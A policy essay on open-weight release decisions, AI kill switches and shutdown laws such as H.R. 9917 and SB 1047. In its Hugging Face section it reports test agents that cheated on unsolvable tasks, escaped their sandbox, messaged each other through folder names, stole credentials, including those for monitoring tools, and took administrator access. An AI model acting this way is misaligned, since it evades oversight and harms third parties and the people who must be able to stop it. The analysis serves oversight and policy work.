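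The comparison should include price. AISI looked at hacking tasks that both Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could solve every time. At advertised prices, each task cost $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the cheaper model, even though it had no new ability on those tasks.

Critics of marginal risk also object that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the damage criminals can do by 5 per cent over the one before. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the damage would be 63 per cent higher. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available two years earlier. This would show the accumulated change, but not how much of it the developer could prevent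 by holding back its own model.

The disagreement is largely about whether other developers will publish anyway. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that open-weight models had closed the gap and that it was too late to restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. The gap was narrowing, but Uren was somewhat early in saying it had closed. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking that it had tested, performed like closed models from before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April. GLM-5.3 followed about two months after Uren wrote. Anthropic's restriction was bound to fail within months, but it was still worth having because it gave defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities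 in critical software.

### How far open-weight models trail

The length of such a head start depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by taking the best open-weight model's score and finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

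The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because no better open-weight model appeared. The gap on the day of release is more useful to a developer estimating how long its lead will last, because it measures a completed wait. That wait was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

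The gap in cybersecurity appears to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months on 16 October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. In its earlier tests, AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure came from a larger set of short tasks, and AISI gave it more weight than the seven-month figure, which came from simulated attacks on whole networks.

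But open models do not always lag furthest in hacking. By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind closed models in general ability and about four months behind in hacking. These results depend heavily on which tests the evaluators use and which models have come out recently, so a developer should treat any single figure as uncertain by at least a couple of months.

### Working out what a delay is worth

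Suppose a developer hosts a model with a valuable but dangerous ability, and expects somebody else to publish an equivalent in *L* months. Keeping the model hosted delays wide access by *L* months. All amounts in the following example are invented.

Publishing now would cause $30 million of extra harm a month until the equivalent model appears, after which the harm would happen anyway. Publishing would also bring owners $10 million a month in benefits, such as privacy and lower costs. Waiting, however briefly, would cause a one-off loss of $100 million from abandoned projects that need the weights now and the cost of setting up vetted access.

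| Invented figures | *L* = 7 months | *L* = 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by hosting | $210 million | $90 million |
| Monthly benefits forgone | $70 million | $30 million |
| One-off loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Result | Hosting is better by $40 million | Publishing is better by $40 million |

Each month of waiting gains a net $20 million, so it takes five months to make up for the one-off loss of $100 million. Without that loss, harm and benefits would both grow in proportion to *L*, and hosting would be better for any delay. The developer should therefore check which losses really are fixed. If those projects could start on another model and switch later, the $100 million estimate is too high.

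The example also leaves out what defenders do with the time. Suppose they can use the hosted model, and the faults they fix in each month of delay prevent another $15 million of damage later. Hosting is then better by $145 million over seven months and by $5 million over three. The $5 million difference is too small to be conclusive, but it shows that a short delay can be worthwhile if defenders are ready to use it. Defenders do not always act quickly enough, and a head start does little for users whose software vendor takes weeks to send out a repair. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

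A small chance of disaster can outweigh everything else in the table. If publishing added a 1-in-2,000 chance each month of an event costing $40 billion, the expected harm would rise by $20 million a month, enough to favour hosting over a three-month period even if defenders did no work. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, but when the calculation is close, a developer has good reason to wait, because it can still publish later but cannot undo publication.

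The two values of *L* roughly match the current estimates for cybersecurity and for general ability, and both can apply to the same model. If hacking is the danger, the developer should use the cybersecurity gap, even if the model's general abilities will be freely available much sooner. The developer should also shorten its estimate if rivals are copying the model through distillation, which hosting does not fully prevent.

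A developer can delay publishing weights without withholding them permanently. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said this was the first time, as far as they knew, that a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay. Two weeks is short compared with the months that defenders had with Mythos Preview, and the weak safeguards that Anthropic's researchers later found suggest that Z.ai did not fix every problem in that time. But if other developers adopt the practice and extend the delay, *L* will grow for all of them.

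### The order of checks before release

The developer should begin with the decisions that are hardest to change later and leave publication until last.

1. *Decide what to leave out of the training data.* Filtering has to happen before training, so the developer must choose which knowledge to exclude at the start.
2. *Test the model as a determined user might alter it.* The testers should use a version without refusals, give it search and other tools, and try to restore any knowledge that the developer filtered out. If the developer cannot test a serious danger, it should keep the model hosted until somebody can.
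3. *Compare each dangerous ability with what people can already get.* The comparison should cover price and ease of use, and include a fixed baseline as well as the latest open-weight model.
4. *Estimate the delay and repeat the calculation with less favourable figures.* If a change of two months in *L* reverses the answer, the developer should wait and collect better evidence.
5. *Offer the model as a hosted service first.* Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, which Brand and Lambert say it let people try under the name "Ox-Alpha" before revealing who had made it. They describe this as a way to build excitement, but a hosted trial also exposes misuse while the developer can still stop it. If the worry is hacking, defenders should get access before the public does.
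6. *Consider a narrower release.* The developer could publish a weaker model, or sell encrypted copies to customers who mainly need privacy. It should write the licence at this stage, with duties for hosting companies that it is actually prepared to enforce.
7. *Have someone outside the release team confirm that every test is complete.* That person should also check that the files about to go online are the ones the testers examined, and should have the authority to stop the release.

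## Building and testing a shutdown

One person can stop the release of a model by refusing to upload the files, but stopping a running model that is causing or threatening harm can take several people at different companies. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a factory has "one big switch" for all its machines, whereas for AI such a switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality".

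In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji describe what could replace it. They use "kill switch" for any means of rapidly shutting down a process that people believe is contributing to harm, from blocking one network address to turning off a data centre. Several bills would require developers to have some kind of kill switch.

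### The levels of a shutdown

An AI system needs electricity, chips, network connections and software, and whoever controls one of these may be able to stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues call these dependencies "intervention levels". The "intervention owner" at each level is the party with the technical means to act, which may not be the model's developer. Each level allows both narrow and broad actions.

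| Level | Who usually holds the means | A narrow action | A broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Data-centre operator, power company | Cut power to one rack of servers | Disconnect the whole site |
| Chips and servers | Data-centre operator, cloud company | Disconnect one chip | Shut down every server in the building |
| Network | Data-centre operator, internet provider | Block one address | Cut the connections between many addresses |
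| Agent software and its credentials | The business using the agent | End one session | Stop all of the company's agents |
| Model access | Developer, cloud partner | Revoke one API key | Withdraw the model from every customer |

Cutting the electricity would be slow for outsiders. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American authorities could not do it quickly within the law. They would first have to find the building, and many data centres have their own backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. People inside the building could cut the power much more easily. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall.

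Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes chips that need regular permission to keep working. Thousands of small circuits in each chip would enable its essential functions only if they had recently received a valid licence. This resembles the key check for encrypted weights, but it would stop any model on the chip, whoever developed it. It would not work on chips already in use. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that made a similar proposal in 2024, said that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge AI chips.

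Data centres could also apply less drastic controls. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on the connections between chips, which would make it harder to use many of them together, and monitoring to work out what kind of job a customer is running.

Businesses can also put switches in their own software to stop AI agents. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs or sending emails. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the shutdown holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A small firm can build something simpler. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested a hard stop, a spending limit, a pause for human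 approval and a control that breaks persistent loops. Hemingway recommends that such controls fail closed, meaning an agent stops if it cannot reach them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well two of its models could exploit software weaknesses, so it turned off some safeguards and gave them a test called ExploitGym. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

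The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. Agents that could not solve their tasks started looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some of them reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, and agents began leaving one another messages in the names of Artifactory folders.

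OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They had already found a way to generate the passing answers, but believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had apparently never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

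The agents got into Hugging Face with credentials they found on the public internet and through flaws in the way the site processed datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of the site's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts about 17,600 actions between 9 July and 13 July, when Hugging Face's security team cut network access. The team did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

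The agents were OpenAI's own, so a developer's power to cut off customers' access was irrelevant here. OpenAI already controlled the servers, the network and the weights, but it did not understand early enough what its agents were doing. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives a similar interpretation. The details of OpenAI's response come from the company itself because METR's investigation did not cover them.

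### The procedure and where it fails

Feldgoise and colleagues match an incident to a mechanism by asking where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to contact them, and how to check that the action worked. The procedure also includes detecting the incident, taking the action and returning to normal service.

1. *Detect the harm.* Monitors miss a lot. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests for a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, monitoring never caught 20 of 40 simulated attacks in ten trials and caught only eight every time. Staff can also misjudge a warning. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. Detection has clearly failed when a victim notices the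 harm before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

2. *Locate the source.* An agent may act through somebody else's machines. OpenAI's agents relayed traffic through another customer's software at the cloud company Modal, and in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) the company said it still did not know which model was behind the attack. Safeguards on hosted models hindered its investigation, because they refused to process the attackers' commands. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. If the activity continues after someone cuts off the suspected source, they have probably found the wrong source or only one of several.

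3. *Choose the least disruptive action that will work.* In early July, OpenAI took the compromised copy of Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet through a different flaw. The action had been too narrow. An action that is too broad produces complaints from people who had nothing to do with the incident.

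4. *Reach whoever holds the switch.* The campaign group behind ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* warns that a developer that spots a problem in another company's system could need hours, days or longer to find the right people and persuade them to act. Communication can fail inside a company too. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI did not yet know how significant the agents' message board was. A long gap in the log between the decision and the first command is a sign that people were passing the request around.

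5. *Act.* A stop command may reach some copies of an agent and miss others, especially if staff have to find each one by hand. Machines that stay busy after the order are the obvious symptom. OpenAI is building a tool to halt tests across the whole company by workload, type of agent or task.

6. *Verify that it worked.* By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family. They found and shut down another version on 29 July. Agents can also leave a way back in. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. Whoever checks a shutdown should therefore look at network traffic and recent logins as well as the list of systems that staff meant to stop.

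7. *Restore service.* If service returns too early, the harm does too. If it returns too late, customers start working around the shutdown. After the break-in, OpenAI decided separately for each workload whether it could restart and under what restrictions. A business also has to find out which jobs stopped halfway, since a payment agent that simply starts again might pay the same invoice twice.

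### Three cases

Suppose a criminal is using a stolen API key to have a hosted model write extortion letters. Vendor control is enough to stop this, because the developer can find the key in its own logs and revoke it within seconds. If a cloud partner runs the service, the developer may need the partner's help. Blocking the criminal's network address would be less reliable, because the criminal can change it and innocent people may share it. Feldgoise and colleagues list disconnecting chips among the possible responses to a malicious user, but that would be needlessly broad here. After revoking the key, the developer should warn its owner and watch other accounts for the same pattern.

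An agent running outside its intended environment is harder to stop. For example, a shipping company might use an agent, built on a hosted model, to check invoices, and the agent might find a password and start changing records on a supplier's server. The agent needs the model to decide each move, so the model's developer can halt it by refusing its requests. But the developer might see only a good customer's agent working with business records, and the shipping company might not know anything was wrong. If the supplier notices first, it can block the agent's connection immediately, but it may not know which developer to call.

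Vendor control helps in this case, but programs that an agent has installed elsewhere can keep running after the vendor cuts off the model. At Hugging Face, the agents' control program checked for new commands every five seconds, and cutting off the model would not have removed it. The supplier would still have to delete any such program, change its own passwords and repair its records. If the agent could switch to another company's model, the original developer would have even less power to stop it.

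If a gang were running copies of an open-weight model on rented servers in four countries and on hacked office computers, the developer could do nothing to stop them. The hosting companies could close the rented accounts and the offices could disconnect their computers, but each could stop only the copies on its own machines. According to Vermeer, shutting down a system on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Chips that needed regular permission to run would help only if the gang's machines contained them and the authoriser knew which ones to refuse. If it didn't know, it would have to stop lawful users as well.

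Defenders would probably do better to protect the gang's likely targets. Fixing the software flaw the gang exploits protects against every copy of the model, including copies nobody has found.

### How much an agent can do before it stops

The time before a shutdown takes effect is the total time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Multiplying it by the agents' rate of work gives a rough estimate of how much they can do before they stop. This table uses invented numbers to compare a company whose staff decide before stopping anything with one that pauses the agents automatically and lets staff review the alarm afterwards.

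| Invented figures | Staff decide first | Automatic pause |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Decision before stopping | 30 minutes | None |
| Execution | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Actions at a steady 10 a minute | 600 | 300 |
| Actions if the rate starts at 10 a minute and doubles every 20 minutes | About 2,020 | About 530 |

Halving the time prevents half of the actions if the agents work at a steady rate, and almost three quarters if they keep recruiting more agents, as in the last row. A faster execution tool would help less in this example, because even an instant one would save only ten minutes.

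False alarms also trigger the automatic pause. If only one alarm in 50 is real and each false alarm stops work for half an hour, the company will lose 24.5 hours of work for every real incident. That loss may be reasonable for a laboratory testing dangerous abilities, but it would be much harder to accept for a hospital that uses a model to warn about drug combinations. Automatic pauses are therefore easiest to justify for experiments and for narrow actions, such as suspending one agent.

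noze counts 7,677 actions at Hugging Face on 11 July, or a little over five a minute. At that rate, agents would take about 160 more actions during a 30-minute decision. The count is a poor measure of the damage, because reading one password can matter more than a thousand failed attempts. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

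OpenAI's response on 19 July was much slower than the times in either column of the table. An alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud store and took over one of the underlying servers. They also solved one of the test's challenges three minutes before the shutdown began.

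OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the staff on call cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown capabilities. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment with hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if staff had taken it more seriously than the one on 27 June.

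### Protecting the switch

Anyone who gains control of a broad shutdown switch can use it to cause an outage. An extortionist could threaten to turn off a model that thousands of businesses use, and a hostile government could do it during a war. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes legally required kill switches on security grounds. The danger is real, as CrowdStrike's update showed even without an attacker. But a developer that hosts a model can already withdraw it from everyone, so the developer has to guard that power against misuse whether or not a law requires a switch. The objection is stronger against new switches, such as permission circuits in every chip, that would give someone a power nobody has now.

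An AI system should not have access to the credentials used to shut it down. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. AI models sometimes interfere with the people and tools overseeing them, so a shutdown should not depend on the model's cooperation or on records it can alter. The means of restoring service need the same protection, because an attacker who can switch a system back on can undo the shutdown.

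For broad actions, a developer can require two people to approve the order from separate devices, so that one stolen password or one angry employee is not enough to trigger it. This can cause delay. Suppose that each authorised person has a 90 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes. If the rule names two particular people, the chance that both answer in time is only 81 per cent. If any two of five people can approve the order, the chance rises above 99.9 per cent, provided that one failure, such as a broken paging system, does not make them all unreachable. A narrow action, such as suspending a single agent, should need only one person because mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

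People with the authority to stop a system may still hesitate to do so. Vermeer told Hall that shutdowns hurt a company's operations and competitive position, so companies have little incentive to order one. Legal scholar Eran Kahana said companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". A written rule such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit helps because an engineer on a night shift does not have to justify a pause that may turn out to be unnecessary.

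Drills show whether these measures work. A developer could start a harmless agent on a machine that the response team does not know about, have it imitate an attack, and time each step until the team has stopped it and restored service. Some drills should take place on a weekend, since the agents did much of their work at Hugging Face on a Saturday and Sunday. Others should assume that the usual manager is away or that the company's login system is down. The team should also test its analysis tools on realistic attack records beforehand, because Hugging Face discovered during its emergency that a hosted model rejected such records.

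## Deciding who may order a shutdown

A drill can show that a developer can stop its model, but someone still has to decide when to stop it. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have left that decision mostly to developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but several of its ideas have since returned.

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and had to write down the conditions under which it would do so. It also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

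A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. An early draft stated this limit less clearly, and supporters of open weights worried that developers would be held responsible for copies on other people's computers. The final wording excluded those copies, so a developer could meet the shutdown duty and still publish weights that nobody could recall.

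Companies that ran large computing clusters also had to be able to stop the machines a customer was using to train or run such a model. This would have helped if the developer had lost control of the model or refused to act. No state official could order a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones proved just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, but he did not single out the shutdown duty.

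### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the federal government order a shutdown itself. The bill (H.R. 9917), sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have taken in at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

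The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its system from answering requests, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

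- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

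None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (simulated attacks to find a system's weaknesses) or other structured testing.

Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take "proportionate" action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the weights and records, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which CISA then verifies.

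The power is broad in that only the second kind of incident requires harm. An agent that switches off a safety check to finish a task faster could count as a loss of control even if nothing else goes wrong. Large developers run so many agents that a determined Secretary could probably find a qualifying incident at most of them. The main limit on the order would then be the requirement that it be "proportionate".

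But the Secretary could give orders only after an incident, not on a warning alone. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill's text, though, credible risk bears only on the measures that companies might have to keep ready.

A company that breaks the rules could pay up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defies an emergency order. A company that only just meets the revenue test takes in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. But a company that takes in more than $20 million a day ($7.3 billion a year) would lose more revenue by obeying a full shutdown than it would pay for ignoring one. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, and a judge's order would probably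 worry the largest developers more than the fine.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists ten cosponsors who joined Moran in September and October, only one of whom is a Republican. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but by then he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls.

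### Which systems the bill would reach

The bill applies most easily to a leading hosted model. Training it cost more than $100 million, businesses reach it through an API, and its developer earned far more than $500 million last year, so the bill would cover it. The developer could already do most of what the bill requires. The bill could also cover a cloud company that sells access to somebody else's model, because the definition depends on who operates the system, not who trained it. However, the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a new company could sell its first successful model for months before any duty applied.

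Suppose instead that a small laboratory spends $120 million on computing to train a model, publishes the weights and earns $30 million a year from support contracts. The system costs enough to meet the bill's threshold, but the laboratory earns too little to be covered. Offering a file for download also may not count as a "similar mechanism" to an API. CISA could change the definitions to include the laboratory, and would have to consider how developers make their weights available, but new definitions would not help the laboratory stop copies on other people's machines. The bill would apply to such a model mainly through any hosting company that earned $500 million from it.

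A rich developer that publishes the weights of an expensive model would be in a more awkward position, because the bill has no exception like SB 1047's for copies outside the developer's control. On a strict reading, the developer must be able to stop every copy, so it could not lawfully publish the weights. On a looser reading, it must only be able to stop the copies it runs. Lieu and Moran should settle this in the text so that Congress does not accidentally ban the publication of powerful models, which would be a much bigger decision than requiring developers to keep a shutdown switch.

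The Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the bill, although the sponsors cite it as a reason for legislation. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes structured testing and concerns systems offered to third parties, whereas the break-in began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Timing may explain the mismatch, since the text on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

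A government lawyer could argue the opposite, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once agents had reached the internet. Even if that argument succeeded, the bill would have made little difference in July. The Secretary could not have sent an order to OpenAI before anyone knew whose agents they were. The 15-day limit, counted from 20 July, would have let OpenAI report as late as 4 August, two weeks after it told the public.

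The sponsors' other example also fits the bill poorly. They say in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill also addresses the problems behind the June export-control order that took two Anthropic models out of service. That order followed a report that researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards. That finding was a warning, and it came from the kind of testing the bill excludes. The bill would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls this way again.

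An amendment would fix much of this by ending the exclusion for tests as soon as a system gets out of its test environment or affects anyone who did not agree to take part. Laboratories could still provoke bad behaviour in isolation without having to report every instance.

### Other proposals and existing powers

Newsom changed his mind about shutdown rules after the summer's incidents. On 18 September 2026 he ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The agencies had to work out how to require a kill switch, outside evaluations of models and independent checks of companies' safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). They also had to propose a wider duty to report losses of control, and Newsom wanted it to cover incidents like the recent break-ins. Such a duty could close the gap H.R. 9917 leaves around testing.

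Four outside experts advised on the work, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies how to regulate AI, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US government's AI safety institute. Among other proposals, they considered embedding independent assessors inside the leading companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes them as wide-ranging. They are not binding until the legislature acts. Newsom has raised the possibility of a special session, but his term ends in January, so the decision may fall to his successor.

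Congress could also restrict what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. That would block much of what Newsom asked for, though perhaps not the switch itself. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but the text of that version had not appeared by the end of the month. Lieu would accept federal minimum requirements but opposes a federal limit on how strict state rules can be.

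Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced a bill in September that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two other bills. Bernie Sanders's would ban artificial superintelligence, and Josh Hawley's covers national security, civil liberties and protections for workers. None of the three had a date for a vote. Senator Mark Warner explained the delay by saying that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

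The European Union already has a power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to the American bill's largest daily fine charged for 75 days.

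Article 93 suits market supervision better than emergencies. The Commission can evaluate a model and hold a "structured dialogue" with its provider before asking for anything, and it has no deadline measured in hours. It need not wait for an incident, so it could act on a finding like the one that preceded the June order. But the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so agents that escape from a laboratory's test may be as hard to reach under European law as under H.R. 9917.

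The British government has rejected a kill switch. In an emergency, ministers might try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations when something threatens serious damage to people's welfare or to security. Those regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, which is a stronger check than anything in the American bill. They would also do little against a model on servers in another country, so in practice Britain depends on the decisions of foreign developers and governments.

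### The developer, a minister, a court or an independent body

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 clearly specifies only who would use them. The possible actions range from suspending one account to stopping a model for everyone, and the bill's list of incidents is too vague for a company to know which action to expect.

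The sponsors can reply that the government will act in a crisis anyway, using laws meant for something else. In a related criticism of the June order, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States has enormous power over leading AI models but no coherent legal framework for using it. A flawed procedure with a named decision-maker, a report to Congress and a right of appeal is better than having no such framework. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down, but those voters could hold almost any view about who should control it.

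Developers have a good claim to decide first. They can see their own logs, know which action would be narrowest, and can act without explaining the problem to an official. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast, and predicts that companies with good controls will win customers. If he is right, many companies will build these controls without a law requiring them.

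A developer has little commercial incentive to shut down its own product and may not recognise the danger, as OpenAI's slow response on 19 July showed. If only developers could order a shutdown, nobody could overrule a developer that disagreed with everyone else about the risk.

A minister can overrule a reluctant company, draw on secret intelligence and answer to voters for the result. But under H.R. 9917, one Secretary would set the definitions, decide whether an incident had occurred, give the order, hear the first appeal and impose the fines. That is a lot of power over companies the government may be in dispute with, such as Anthropic, which has been in court against the Department of War. A Secretary who wanted to punish a developer could order a shutdown over a minor incident, and the model would stay off during the appeal. Even the threat of a shutdown might win concessions.

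TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* quotes a commentator who says that authority invites political or commercial abuse if it is too concentrated and is useless when it matters if it is too diffuse. It would be absurd to require three departments and a judge to agree before anyone could suspend a single agent, but reckless to let one person switch off a model that thousands of hospitals use, for as long as that person likes.

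Judges are better protected from political pressure, but they rarely understand the technology and usually hear from both sides before deciding, which takes time. American surveillance law avoids this delay in emergencies. The Attorney General can approve foreign-intelligence surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. A shutdown law could work the same way, but the judge would at first see mostly the government's evidence and might hesitate to restart a system that officials called dangerous.

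An independent regulator could employ people who understand the systems and keep them in touch with developers between crises. Nuclear power has had such a regulator for decades. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Nobody had been hurt, but the commission had the expertise to judge that the risk was unacceptable. The United States has no comparable body for AI, and building one would take years. The new regulator would have to compete with AI companies for staff and might grow too close to those companies. California's embedded assessors could supply some of the same expertise sooner, without needing the power to order a shutdown.

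These options work better in sequence than as alternatives. The developer should have a legal duty to take narrow action at once, such as suspending an agent or an account. If it fails to act, or if the danger requires broader action, a minister should be able to order a shutdown that expires after, say, 72 hours. Only a court should be able to extend it, after hearing from the developer and from technical experts who work for neither side. A mistaken order does less damage if it is short, so the law could allow one before any incident, on strong evidence of danger. That would fill the gap in H.R. 9917 without giving the Secretary an open-ended power.

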